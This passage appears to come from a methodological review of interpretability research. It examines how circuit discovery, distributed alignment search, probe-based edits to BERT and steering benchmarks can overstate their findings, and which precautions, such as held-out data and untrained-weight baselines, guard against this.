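The separate test set proved useful for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. On the selection set, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the test set, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. A study that stopped at the selection set could have reported a positive finding. The same model passed when the edit replaced the component instead of erasing it, but that edit was about three to twelve times as large as the edits along the control directions, which could explain the difference.

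The rule for choosing the layer is open to question. It selected layers 2 and 3, where the model has barely transformed the words of the cue, and Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the model might use the cue elsewhere. Eftekharizadeh did not choose the layer by an intervention's effect because this would bias the later test. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that with independent test data, researchers can select by any criterion, even the test statistic. Choosing the layer by intervention on the development set would therefore not have carried chance effects into the test result. It might have favoured a layer where almost any edit has an effect, but the control directions were included to detect that. The stricter rule probably made the experiment less likely to find a real effect.

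### Checking a finding on two halves

A split-half check is a simpler precaution. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from a dataset of paired responses, where one response in each pair is marked as preferred. They grouped the pairs by topic and looked for SAE features that were unusually common in the preferred responses within a topic. They ranked these associations by size, but kept only those with the same sign in both halves of the data.

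Requiring an association to have the same sign in both halves of the data is a weak check. An association that is pure noise passes half the time, and one that ranks highly passes more often, because the ranking used both halves. Let Z be the effect in the full data, in standard errors, and let D be the difference between the two halves' effects, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The signs agree whenever |D| < |Z|. For the best of 1,000 useless features, with Z = 3.2, this happens about 99.9% of the time. The check therefore mostly removes effects that are small compared with their noise. Ranking the associations on one half and measuring them on the other would be stricter.

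The researchers also ran a much better test, in which they trained the model and compared the predicted changes with the actual changes in its responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variation for features ranked across the whole dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. The responses were new, but the researchers used the same SAE to make the predictions and to measure the outcome.

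### Circuits scored by the ablations that found them

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe produces a behaviour. ACDC, a common search method, replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from a corrupted input, and discards the connection if the model's output barely changes. To score the finished circuit, researchers replace the signals on all the discarded connections and check that the output is still about right. If they use the same examples to find and score the circuit, the score largely repeats the search criterion. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, call this "validation circularity" and list it among the limitations of their method.

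The usual score is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer, measured with only the circuit C intact, with nothing intact (∅), or with the full model G. A held-out set can't independently test a circuit if it was also used to choose that circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that researchers generally add connections until faithfulness on the held-out set reaches a target, often 80%. The stopping rule then guarantees a score of 80% on that set.

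In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence of words, and searched for separate circuits for rarer and more common words. They chose ACDC's threshold on a validation set drawn from a mixed sample of words, used the same threshold throughout, and scored the circuits on separate test examples. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on new examples with words of similar frequency.

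Their work also shows that researchers need to score exactly the circuit they claim to have found. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search discarded. Keeping the discarded connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Circuits often change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated it on 100 datasets resampled from the original and found that small changes in the data could produce very different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for words of the same frequency, dividing the number of connections that two circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average overlap ranged from 0.385 to 0.795, depending on the model.

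However, different circuits can work equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found only in one frequency group's circuit and added them to a shared core. Accuracy on the other groups rose 81–97% as much as on the original group. They found a similar pattern for subject–verb agreement. Low overlap is therefore strong evidence against a claim to have found *the* circuit, but not against a claim that a particular circuit is sufficient.

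To make the list of components more stable, *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component only if its probability of being selected exceeds a threshold, and reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs on image models. A stable list can still be wrong, since a biased search can produce the same error every time.

New prompt templates are a harder test than new examples of an old template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the agreement templates they gave GPT-2 small fall into two groups. Circuits overlap substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

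Rai and colleagues measured the loss of faithfulness directly. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the syntax or adding more people to a story, and used 600 prompts per variant to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They then tested each circuit on other variants of its task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth item.

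A circuit that fails in this way may be real but apply to fewer inputs than the researchers claimed, rather than being a chance finding. Conversely, a random split of a mixed dataset can hide the presence of several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a half-and-half mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On held-out examples, its faithfulness was 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for the box questions, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Researchers should therefore report results for each template as well as the average.

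Testing on new examples also doesn't remove biases that come from the type of ablation. In the experiment with rare and common words, the added connections helped slightly more on their own frequency group, and this advantage was statistically significant. The search had replaced discarded signals with signals from a corrupted input. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used the signals' averages instead, the advantage was no longer significant in any model, and they concluded that it probably came from the ablation method. Scoring a circuit with a second type of ablation takes little extra work and can help detect this problem.

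### What new examples cannot fix

Splitting the data protects against choices that succeeded by chance on particular examples, but not against a method that would succeed on any example. An edit along a probe's own direction raises that probe's reading on every sentence, so it would succeed on any number of new sentences. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible map trained to make interventions succeed can pass on held-out examples even when the model itself has never been trained.

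## Maps trained to make the intervention succeed

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function from the network's activations to new coordinates, so that swapping some of these coordinates between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. They use the same map to locate the algorithm's variable and to perform the swap, and they train it to achieve the success they later report.

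### When a network implements an algorithm

DAS is based on causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a simple algorithm to describe a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. For two circles and two stars the answer is yes, because the objects match in both pairs. It is also yes for a circle with a star and a square with a moon, because the objects differ in both. For two circles and a square with a moon it is no. A simple algorithm for the task is

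L = (x₁ = x₂), R = (x₃ = x₄), answer = (L = R)

A network that always answers correctly doesn't necessarily compute L and R, so researchers have to intervene to find out. In the algorithm, they can set L to "false", leave R alone and recalculate the answer. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each such intervention has a counterpart in the network with the same effect:

τ(result of running the network after i) = result of running the algorithm after ω(i)

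Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables.

The new values usually come from real inputs. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on a base input and a source input, then set a variable in the base run to its value from the source run.

### How DAS works

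A variable such as L seldom has neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues recount an earlier experiment on a network trained for this task, in which researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons but succeeded after rotating the activations. DAS searches for such a rotation:

1. Propose an algorithm and choose a layer of the network.
2. Set up an alignment map φ, so that an activation h becomes z = φ(h). Reserve some coordinates of z for each variable. The remaining coordinates hold everything the algorithm does not mention.
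3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply φ to both activations.
4. Replace the base's coordinates for L with the source's.
5. Convert the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹, and let the network continue from there.
6. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and take its answer as the target.
7. Adjust φ by gradient descent to make the network's output closer to the target. The network's own weights don't change.

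Suppose a network has two neurons and represents "true" as 1 and "false" as −1. Its activations are h = ((L + R)/√2, (L − R)/√2), where L and R represent whether the left and right pairs match. It answers yes when the first activation has the larger absolute value. In the base input, both pairs match, so h = (1.41, 0) and the answer is yes. In the source input, neither pair matches, so h = (−1.41, 0) and the answer is also yes. If L comes from the source and R from the base, the algorithm's answer is no.

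Copying either neuron from the source leaves the network's output at yes. But if φ turns the axes by 45°, the new coordinates are L and R. The base becomes (1, 1) and the source (−1, −1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, 1). φ⁻¹ converts this to the activation (0, −1.41), for which the network outputs no.

The score is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

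IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

A score of 1 for every variable means that the interventions have the same effect on the network and on the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states this more formally. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 0.5.

A perfect score does not establish what the coordinates represent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for two variables: whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. The entailment representation consisted of smaller representations of which words were present, but the equality representation did not break down this way.

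Here φ is the extraction map and φ⁻¹ writes the edit. Training adjusts both to produce the target answer, so DAS is an output-trained design. Researchers normally compute IIA on new pairs of inputs, but this does not rule out that the map itself performs the computation they credit to the network.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

A rotation can do only a limited amount of work, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The result covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, which are the ones DAS uses. It rests on five assumptions:

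- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

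These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, because some language models have tokens that they can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.

The two-number model from the discussion of probes shows how a map can supply an algorithm that the model lacks. Let a (for the subject) and b (for the noun nearest the verb) be 1 for plural and −1 for singular. As before, only a decides the verb. A different algorithm first checks whether the two nouns have the same number. If they do, it gives the verb the nearest noun's number, and otherwise it gives the verb the opposite. This algorithm always produces the right verb, but the model doesn't use it.

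Let φ(a, b) = (ab, b). The first coordinate is 1 when the nouns match and −1 when they don't. Take a base input (1, 1), where both nouns are plural, and a source input (1, −1), where only the subject is plural. If the algorithm takes the result of its check from the source, it gets a mismatch, reverses the base's plural nearest noun, and picks a singular verb. In the network, φ converts the two activations to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, 1), and φ⁻¹, which divides the first coordinate by the second, returns (−1, 1). Because a is now negative, the model also picks a singular verb. The model and the algorithm pick the same verb for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%.

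No rotation can do this. Swapping one coordinate along a unit vector (u₁, u₂) changes a from 1 to 1 − 2u₁u₂, which is never negative because u₁u₂ is at most ½. The nonlinear map succeeds because φ⁻¹ multiplies or divides by b, the step of the algorithm that the model lacks.

The proof of the theorem uses a more extreme map, φ, that gives every input a code in which each single coordinate is enough to identify the input. When researchers swap coordinates between two inputs, they get a mixed code that identifies both and doesn't belong to any natural activation. The inverse map, φ⁻¹, can therefore send the mixed code to any activation, so it is defined as, in effect, a lookup table that sends each mixed code to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

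### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map and compared them.

| Map | What φ does | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing: the search only picks neurons | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Linear | Rotates or reflects the activation | Each variable has its own directions |
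| Reversible network | Passes the activation through invertible nonlinear layers | Almost nothing |

Each layer of a reversible network splits the activation into two halves and adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so the whole map is easy to invert however many layers it has.

They first trained a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, to over 99% accuracy on the task with two pairs of objects. For each algorithm, they then trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithms that compute L fell substantially in the third layer. With reversible networks, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. A researcher might therefore conclude that the network keeps L as a separate variable only in the early layers if they used linear maps, but not if they used reversible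 networks.

One algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, stayed near 50% with every map. A follow-up experiment suggests that the score was low because the map was too small. The map got no more than 55% of its 1.28 million training swaps right, but when the researchers trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of those right. The low score therefore doesn't show whether the network has the algorithm, and neither would a high score.

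They also applied the maps to networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. In the small network, the most complex reversible map still reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes a network that answers correctly. The high score is possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, so the map can alter the activation before every scored answer.

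The results for language models were more striking. The task was to work out which of two named people receives something, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn this task in training. With reversible maps, all four reached 100% IIA while their weights were still random, and the two smaller models scored lower after training.

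A map can therefore achieve a perfect score on a network that has no algorithm. The test sentences were not used to train the map, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. Most likely, the map had learned how this particular random network represents each name in the training sentences, and used this to produce the right one.

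In the same test on new names, the trained model's IIA was still perfect with a reversible map and reasonably high with a linear one. This is much better evidence that something in the trained model tracks who is giving, because the map could not have relied on the names it was trained on. It is weaker evidence for the exact algorithm. To test that, researchers could fit a deliberately wrong algorithm to the same trained model and see whether it also transfers to new names.

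### A reply from the theory's developers

Geiger and Icard, who helped develop both causal abstraction and DAS, accept the theorem in their paper with Harding and place it in an older debate. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. One response was to require that the object's parts also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if any translation between object and computation is allowed.

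Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep the broad definition of implementation. The map gives researchers perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms, letting them change one variable while leaving the others alone. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer for a single fixed behaviour of a single network. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and most of the maps that the theorem permits don't help predict that.

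If a child has solved the task with shapes and faces by computing L and R, the child should also solve it with arrows, once they can tell up from down. If the child fails, we should conclude that whatever stood for "same" did so only for faces. Similarly, if a language model has a general procedure for checking whether a price lies between two numbers, that procedure should work for prices in Turkish lira as well as dollars. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on such variants.

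The two papers disagree mainly about what to call the problem. Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous when φ is unrestricted, while Geiger and colleagues hold that the claim of implementation is true but may be uninformative. Either way, a high IIA from an unrestricted map is not evidence for the proposed algorithm over its rivals, since they could all get the same score.

Geiger and colleagues overstate one point in their favour when they write that reversible networks could not learn the required maps, which would suggest that the theorem has little practical importance. The networks failed only on the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, the reversible maps came close to a perfect score.

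### Rotations can mislead too

Restricting φ to rotations rules out the lookup table, but a rotation can still pick out a direction that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction, described earlier, inside a layer of GPT-2 small.

Splitting the data did not prevent this, even though Makelov and colleagues used different names, objects, places and templates in the test sentences than in the training sentences. The more likely cause is the shape of the layer. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later. Some of these dimensions still vary with the input, so DAS can combine one of them with a normally inactive direction, as in the toy network described earlier. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they could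 find a direction with an even stronger effect.

They found the same pattern when they changed facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

DAS also found a direction that passed their checks, in the residual stream after the same layer of GPT-2 small.

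| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, a direction is "disconnected" if the three attention heads that mainly copy the right name don't respond to it. Makelov and colleagues also worked out, without DAS, which direction these heads respond to most strongly. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. The residual stream is a safer place to search because everything the model has computed at that token position passes through it, so no signal can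 bypass the patched activation. Inside a single layer, an inactive direction can act alongside the main signal.

Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion also covers good explanations, and that the examples in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network (x, 0, x), with output 2h₂ + h₃, shows why the definition is a problem. In the original coordinates, h₃ carries x to the output, and the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes a number that has no effect with one that is always zero. But we can describe the same network with different axes:

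| Axis | Value for input x | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 times this value, which is x |
| (1, −1, 2)/√6 | 3x/√6 | None |
| (1, −1, −1)/√3 | Always 0 | −√3 times this value, so normally 0 |

Now the "illusory" direction is the one that carries x. The original h₃ is a mixture of the other two axes, one that has no effect and one that is always zero. We cannot tell from the network's behaviour which description is right.

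Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but answer that in a real transformer, a similar change of axes would have to mix the activations of different components, such as a layer's neurons and the residual stream. So whether the illusion is real depends partly on whether the division into components reflects how the model computes or is just a convenient description. The division matters for claims about a particular layer, because those claims refer to it.

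The other unresolved disagreement is about how large an effect has to be. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure if the patch it finds changes so few answers. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect important because several components often contribute to the same answer, and three with effects of this size would be enough to change it. Geiger co-authored both the reply by Wu and colleagues and the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

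### Precautions and their costs

Of the four main ways to make a high IIA more informative, only a comparison with untrained weights exposes both of the misleading results above. The other three miss the direction inside GPT-2's layer.

| Precaution | Perfect IIA in untrained Pythia models | Direction inside GPT-2's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the map's complexity in advance | Exposed if the map is linear | Missed: the map was already linear |
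| Report IIA against complexity | Exposed: simple maps score lower | Missed for the same reason |
| Test on new content | Exposed by new names | Missed: it worked on new names and templates |
| Repeat with untrained weights | Exposed | Exposed by randomising the layer |

**Fixing the complexity** means choosing the type of map, its size and the number of coordinates per variable before seeing any IIA results. The number of coordinates matters because Sutter and colleagues generally found higher IIA when they swapped more of them. With ordinary DAS, researchers must find this number by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns it during training. This saves work, but it also lets training adjust the number of coordinates to raise the score.

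Linear maps can miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. Language models also seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this is less of a problem because a linear map can swap both coordinates of the plane containing the circle. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that clearly required a nonlinear map. A linear map is therefore a sensible default for language models, though a low score with one does not prove that the variable is absent.

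**Reporting IIA against map complexity** avoids choosing a single map. Sutter and colleagues did this for Pythia-410m at different stages of training. The model starts to learn the task with the two names at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only as training advanced, and the linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The simpler maps' scores followed the model's ability much more closely.

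Sutter and colleagues could not find a formal justification for choosing the simplest successful map, though they share the intuition that it is the right one. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a complex probe may learn a property by itself instead of reading it from the model, and they never settled on a rule. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may be contributing something too.

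A complexity curve also takes a lot of compute, since each point requires training a new map, and the low points can be unreliable. In one run on an untrained model, the map's error barely fell for thousands of steps, then dropped suddenly after step 6,000. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they would have reported a low IIA for a map that could succeed. When they repeated the experiment on five versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random starting points, they could not align one version even with a reversible map, although it had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

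**Testing on new content** requires data in which researchers can change the content without changing the algorithm's variable. For subject–verb agreement, they could train φ on one set of nouns and test it on another, as in the grouped splits described earlier. This makes the training set less varied, so if φ fails on the new nouns, the network may lack a general variable, or φ may have seen too few nouns to find it.

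Repeating the search on untrained weights directly estimates how much of the score φ can produce without what the network learned. Researchers should use the same type of map, the same data and the same amount of map training for both networks. If both networks score 100%, the result is no evidence for the algorithm, though the trained network may still implement it. If the claim is about one layer, it is better to randomise only that layer, as Makelov and colleagues did, because the rest of the model can then still respond normally to the edit.

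This comparison at least doubles the computing time and works best when combined with new content. With a reversible map, the trained and untrained Pythia-410m both reached a perfect score on familiar names, but only the trained model did on new names.

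## Judging an edit with separate probes and with the model's behaviour

DAS is trained on the same kind of success that researchers later report. Researchers can avoid this overlap by judging an edit with a readout that the editing method did not train. One is a validation probe, which they train separately from the probe that makes the edit and use only to judge the result. Another is the model's own output, such as the verb it produces.

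### Two sets of probes for BERT

Canby and colleagues used validation probes to compare six ways of editing BERT's activations. They took sentences from Wikipedia, hid the verb, and tracked two properties at the verb's position. The first was whether the subject was singular or plural, which should determine the verb's form. The second, which should not affect the verb, was the number of a noun in a prepositional phrase just before it, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys locks the door".

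Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on 40% of the sentences and the editing probes on another 40%, and kept 20% for testing. The two properties are correlated in ordinary text. Among the test sentences with a noun of this kind, the subject is plural about 24% of the time when the noun is singular and about 44% when it is plural. To remove this correlation from the validation probes' data, they kept only the largest subset in which the two properties were independent and their overall proportions were unchanged. They left the correlation in the editing probes' data because researchers can't always remove it in practice.

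On unedited activations from the last layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4%. Without this check, a change in a probe's output after an edit would be weak evidence of what the edit had changed.

### How a second probe can repeat the first one's mistake

The resampling matters more than the separate training. In the two-number model, a decides the verb and b only tracks the nearest noun. Suppose the subject and the nearest noun have the same number in 98% of sentences. Suppose also that b is always exactly 1 or −1, while a varies around 1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If we fit a probe for the subject's number by ordinary least squares, its weights are

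weight on a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)

weight on b = vρ / (1 + v − ρ²)

where ρ = 0.96 is the correlation between the two nouns' numbers and v = 0.25 is the variance of the noise in a. This gives w = (0.24, 0.73). The probe relies mostly on b, because b is less noisy and almost always gives the right answer.

Suppose we edit the activation of a singular sentence, (−1, −1), along w until its probe reading matches that of a plural sentence. The activation becomes (−0.21, 1.40) and the reading rises from −0.97 to 0.97, but a is still negative, so the model still produces a singular verb.

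A second probe, trained on new sentences with the same correlation, learns the same weights, so it also reads 0.97 and wrongly indicates that the edit worked. If we resample its training data so that ρ = 0, its weights become (0.8, 0) and it reads −0.17, which is still singular. A probe for the nearest noun's number would show that b has changed from −1 to 1.40, so the edit changed the wrong property.

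Resampling works only for properties that researchers have thought of and labelled. If number also correlates with a third, unlabelled property, both sets of probes can still learn to rely on that property.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues score each edit using the total variation distance between two lists of probabilities, δ(p, q), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities. It is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when no outcome has a positive probability in both.

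Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit changes the property it is meant to change. Let p be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit. For an edit that reverses a property, such as from singular to plural,

completeness = 1 − δ(p, q)

where q puts all the probability on the new value. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9.

Some edits are meant to remove a property instead. In that case q gives each of the k possible values the same probability, and

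completeness = 1 − δ(p, q) × k / (k − 1)

The last factor stretches the scale so that the worst possible score is 0. For grammatical number, k is 2. A probe that still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 is 0.4 from an even split, so completeness is 0.2.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changes other properties. If r and r′ are the probabilities for another property before and after the edit, then

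selectivity = 1 − δ(r′, r) / m

where m is the largest change possible from r. If the probe's probability that the nearest noun is singular falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67.

Both scores are averages over the test sentences. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but almost no completeness if it was meant to reverse a property. The ordinary average of the two scores is about 0.5, while their harmonic mean is close to 0.

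### The same classifiers, used to remove and to reverse

Two of the six methods allow an unusually direct comparison. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the repeated erasure with linear probes that Lasri and colleagues applied to BERT. AlterRep uses the same probes, but adds their directions back with the opposite value. To make an activation plural, it computes

x′ = Px + α Σ |wᵢ·x| wᵢ

Here P removes all the probe directions, each wᵢ is a probe direction pointing towards "plural", and α sets the strength. To make the activation singular, the edit subtracts the sum instead.

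| Method, last layer of BERT | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses number, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

For AlterRep, reliability is 2 × 1.00 × 0.72 / 1.72, or about 0.83. The validation probe is practically certain of the new number in every sentence, but the edit also noticeably changes what the activation says about the other noun. For INLP, reliability is 2 × 0.33 × 0.78 / 1.11, or about 0.46. A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the probe still gives one of the two numbers a probability of about 83%. (The paper's discussion puts INLP's completeness at 0.35, but only 0.33 is consistent with its reliability.)

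The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every number in the activation by the same small amount, up or down, depending on which direction raises the probability a nonlinear probe assigns to the new value. It comes close to AlterRep in completeness but damages the other property much more than AlterRep does.

These are the scores at each method's best strength. Choosing the strength by the same scores that are reported can inflate them, but the effect is negligible here because there are about 305,000 test sentences and the standard errors are below 0.002.

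The comparison between linear and nonlinear edits is less settled. In the 2024 version of the paper, nonlinear edits were the most reliable in BERT's first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. In the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable.

The scores also depend on the type of validation probe. The results above used small neural networks as probes, which predicted both properties better than linear probes did. When Canby and colleagues used linear validation probes, INLP and RLACE appeared more complete and less selective. A linear edit can hide a property from linear probes but leave traces that a nonlinear probe can still detect. Researchers who claim that an edit has removed a property should therefore use a validation probe at least as flexible as the model's later layers might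 need to be to recover it, or at least report results from more than one type of probe.

### Probes that have never seen an edited activation

Validation probes are trained on ordinary activations but used on edited ones. Canby and colleagues warn that this may explain why the two removal methods score so badly. If we reverse the subject's number in "the boy with the keys", the result should resemble the activation from a real sentence with "boys". But no English sentence has a subject like "boy" with its number removed, so the probe's training data contains nothing comparable, and we don't know what the probe will do with such an activation.

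Suppose INLP removed number perfectly, and the validation probe then predicted the proportions in its training data, where about 70% of subjects are singular. Its prediction would be 0.2 away from an even split, so perfect removal would score 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. INLP's actual score is lower, so the uneven training data could explain only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from leftover information about number or from the probe's erratic response to unfamiliar activations, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

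Canby and colleagues reject training the validation probe on edited activations as a remedy, because BERT's own weights stay fixed during the experiment. A probe that learned to find faint traces of number after an erasure would measure what a retrained model could recover, not what BERT can use. This is a good argument for keeping the probe fixed, but it does not guarantee that the probe and BERT will respond to a strange activation in the same way.

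Unfamiliar activations can also make an edit look better than it is. A linear probe's probability keeps approaching 1 as an activation moves further past the boundary, even far outside the range of natural activations. Near-perfect completeness is therefore more convincing if the probe's readings on the edited activations are similar to its readings on real plural sentences.

Canby and colleagues think the problem is with the idea of removing a property, not with INLP or RLACE specifically. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that two other methods remove information in a more targeted way. This suggests that the choice of method matters too, although better targeting would mainly improve selectivity, which was not INLP's weak point in BERT.

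With SAEs, part of the mismatch is easy to avoid by fitting the probes on unedited activations that have already passed through the decoder. The probes' training data then includes the decoder's reconstruction error, so researchers would not mistake that error for an effect of the edit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment outside language models that used this method. The researchers suppressed features related to a clinical concept, and kept the probes for the target and other concepts fixed as they increased the strength of the suppression. In some cases, age and disease were so entangled that the researchers could not suppress either one alone.

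### Counting words in the model's output

To find out whether the model uses what a validation probe detects, researchers have to let the model continue and look at its output.

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. They compared probes, SAEs, the logit lens and the tuned lens in four language models, using ten topics and 210 prompts. For each topic, they increased the matching feature and counted the edit as a success if the topic's word appeared in the generated text. A strong enough edit can make a model produce the word in the middle of nonsense, so they plotted success against coherence. As a baseline, they asked for the topic in the prompt.

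The two lenses did better than SAEs and probes at making the models mention a simple, concrete topic. Success varied considerably across features and models. The edits often made the text less coherent and overall did worse than prompting.

### When a method shares a matrix with its success metric

The logit lens probably has an advantage in this benchmark unrelated to how well it explains the model. Its features are the words in the unembedding matrix, and the model uses the same matrix to choose the words the benchmark counts.

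Suppose the word is "coffee" and its vector in the unembedding matrix is u. The lens edit adds a vector e to the activation, chosen to raise the score u·x. Since later layers only add to the residual stream, e is still there at the end. If we ignore the final normalisation step,

change in the logit of "coffee" = u·e + u·(change in what the later layers add)

The first term does not depend on how the later layers respond to the edit. When we edit with the logit lens, we choose e to make this term large. An edit with an SAE feature or a probe may also have a positive first term, but neither is built to produce one. Near the last layer, the first term is almost the whole effect, as we saw for "is" and "are". In earlier layers, the second term can outweigh it.

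A modest increase in the logit for "coffee" is enough to produce a success, even if the model never represents the text as being about coffee. If the word normally has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each position, raising its logit by 5 multiplies its odds by about 148, giving a probability of about 1.5%. The chance that it appears at least once in 30 tokens then rises from 0.3% to about 36%.

The choice of topics may help the lenses further. Bhalla and colleagues chose topics partly because the unembedding matrix has an entry for them. This makes the comparison practical, but it also guarantees a matching feature for the logit lens, whereas someone has to find an SAE feature that responds to the topic. The tuned lens benefits in much the same way, because it uses the same matrix and is trained to predict the model's final output.

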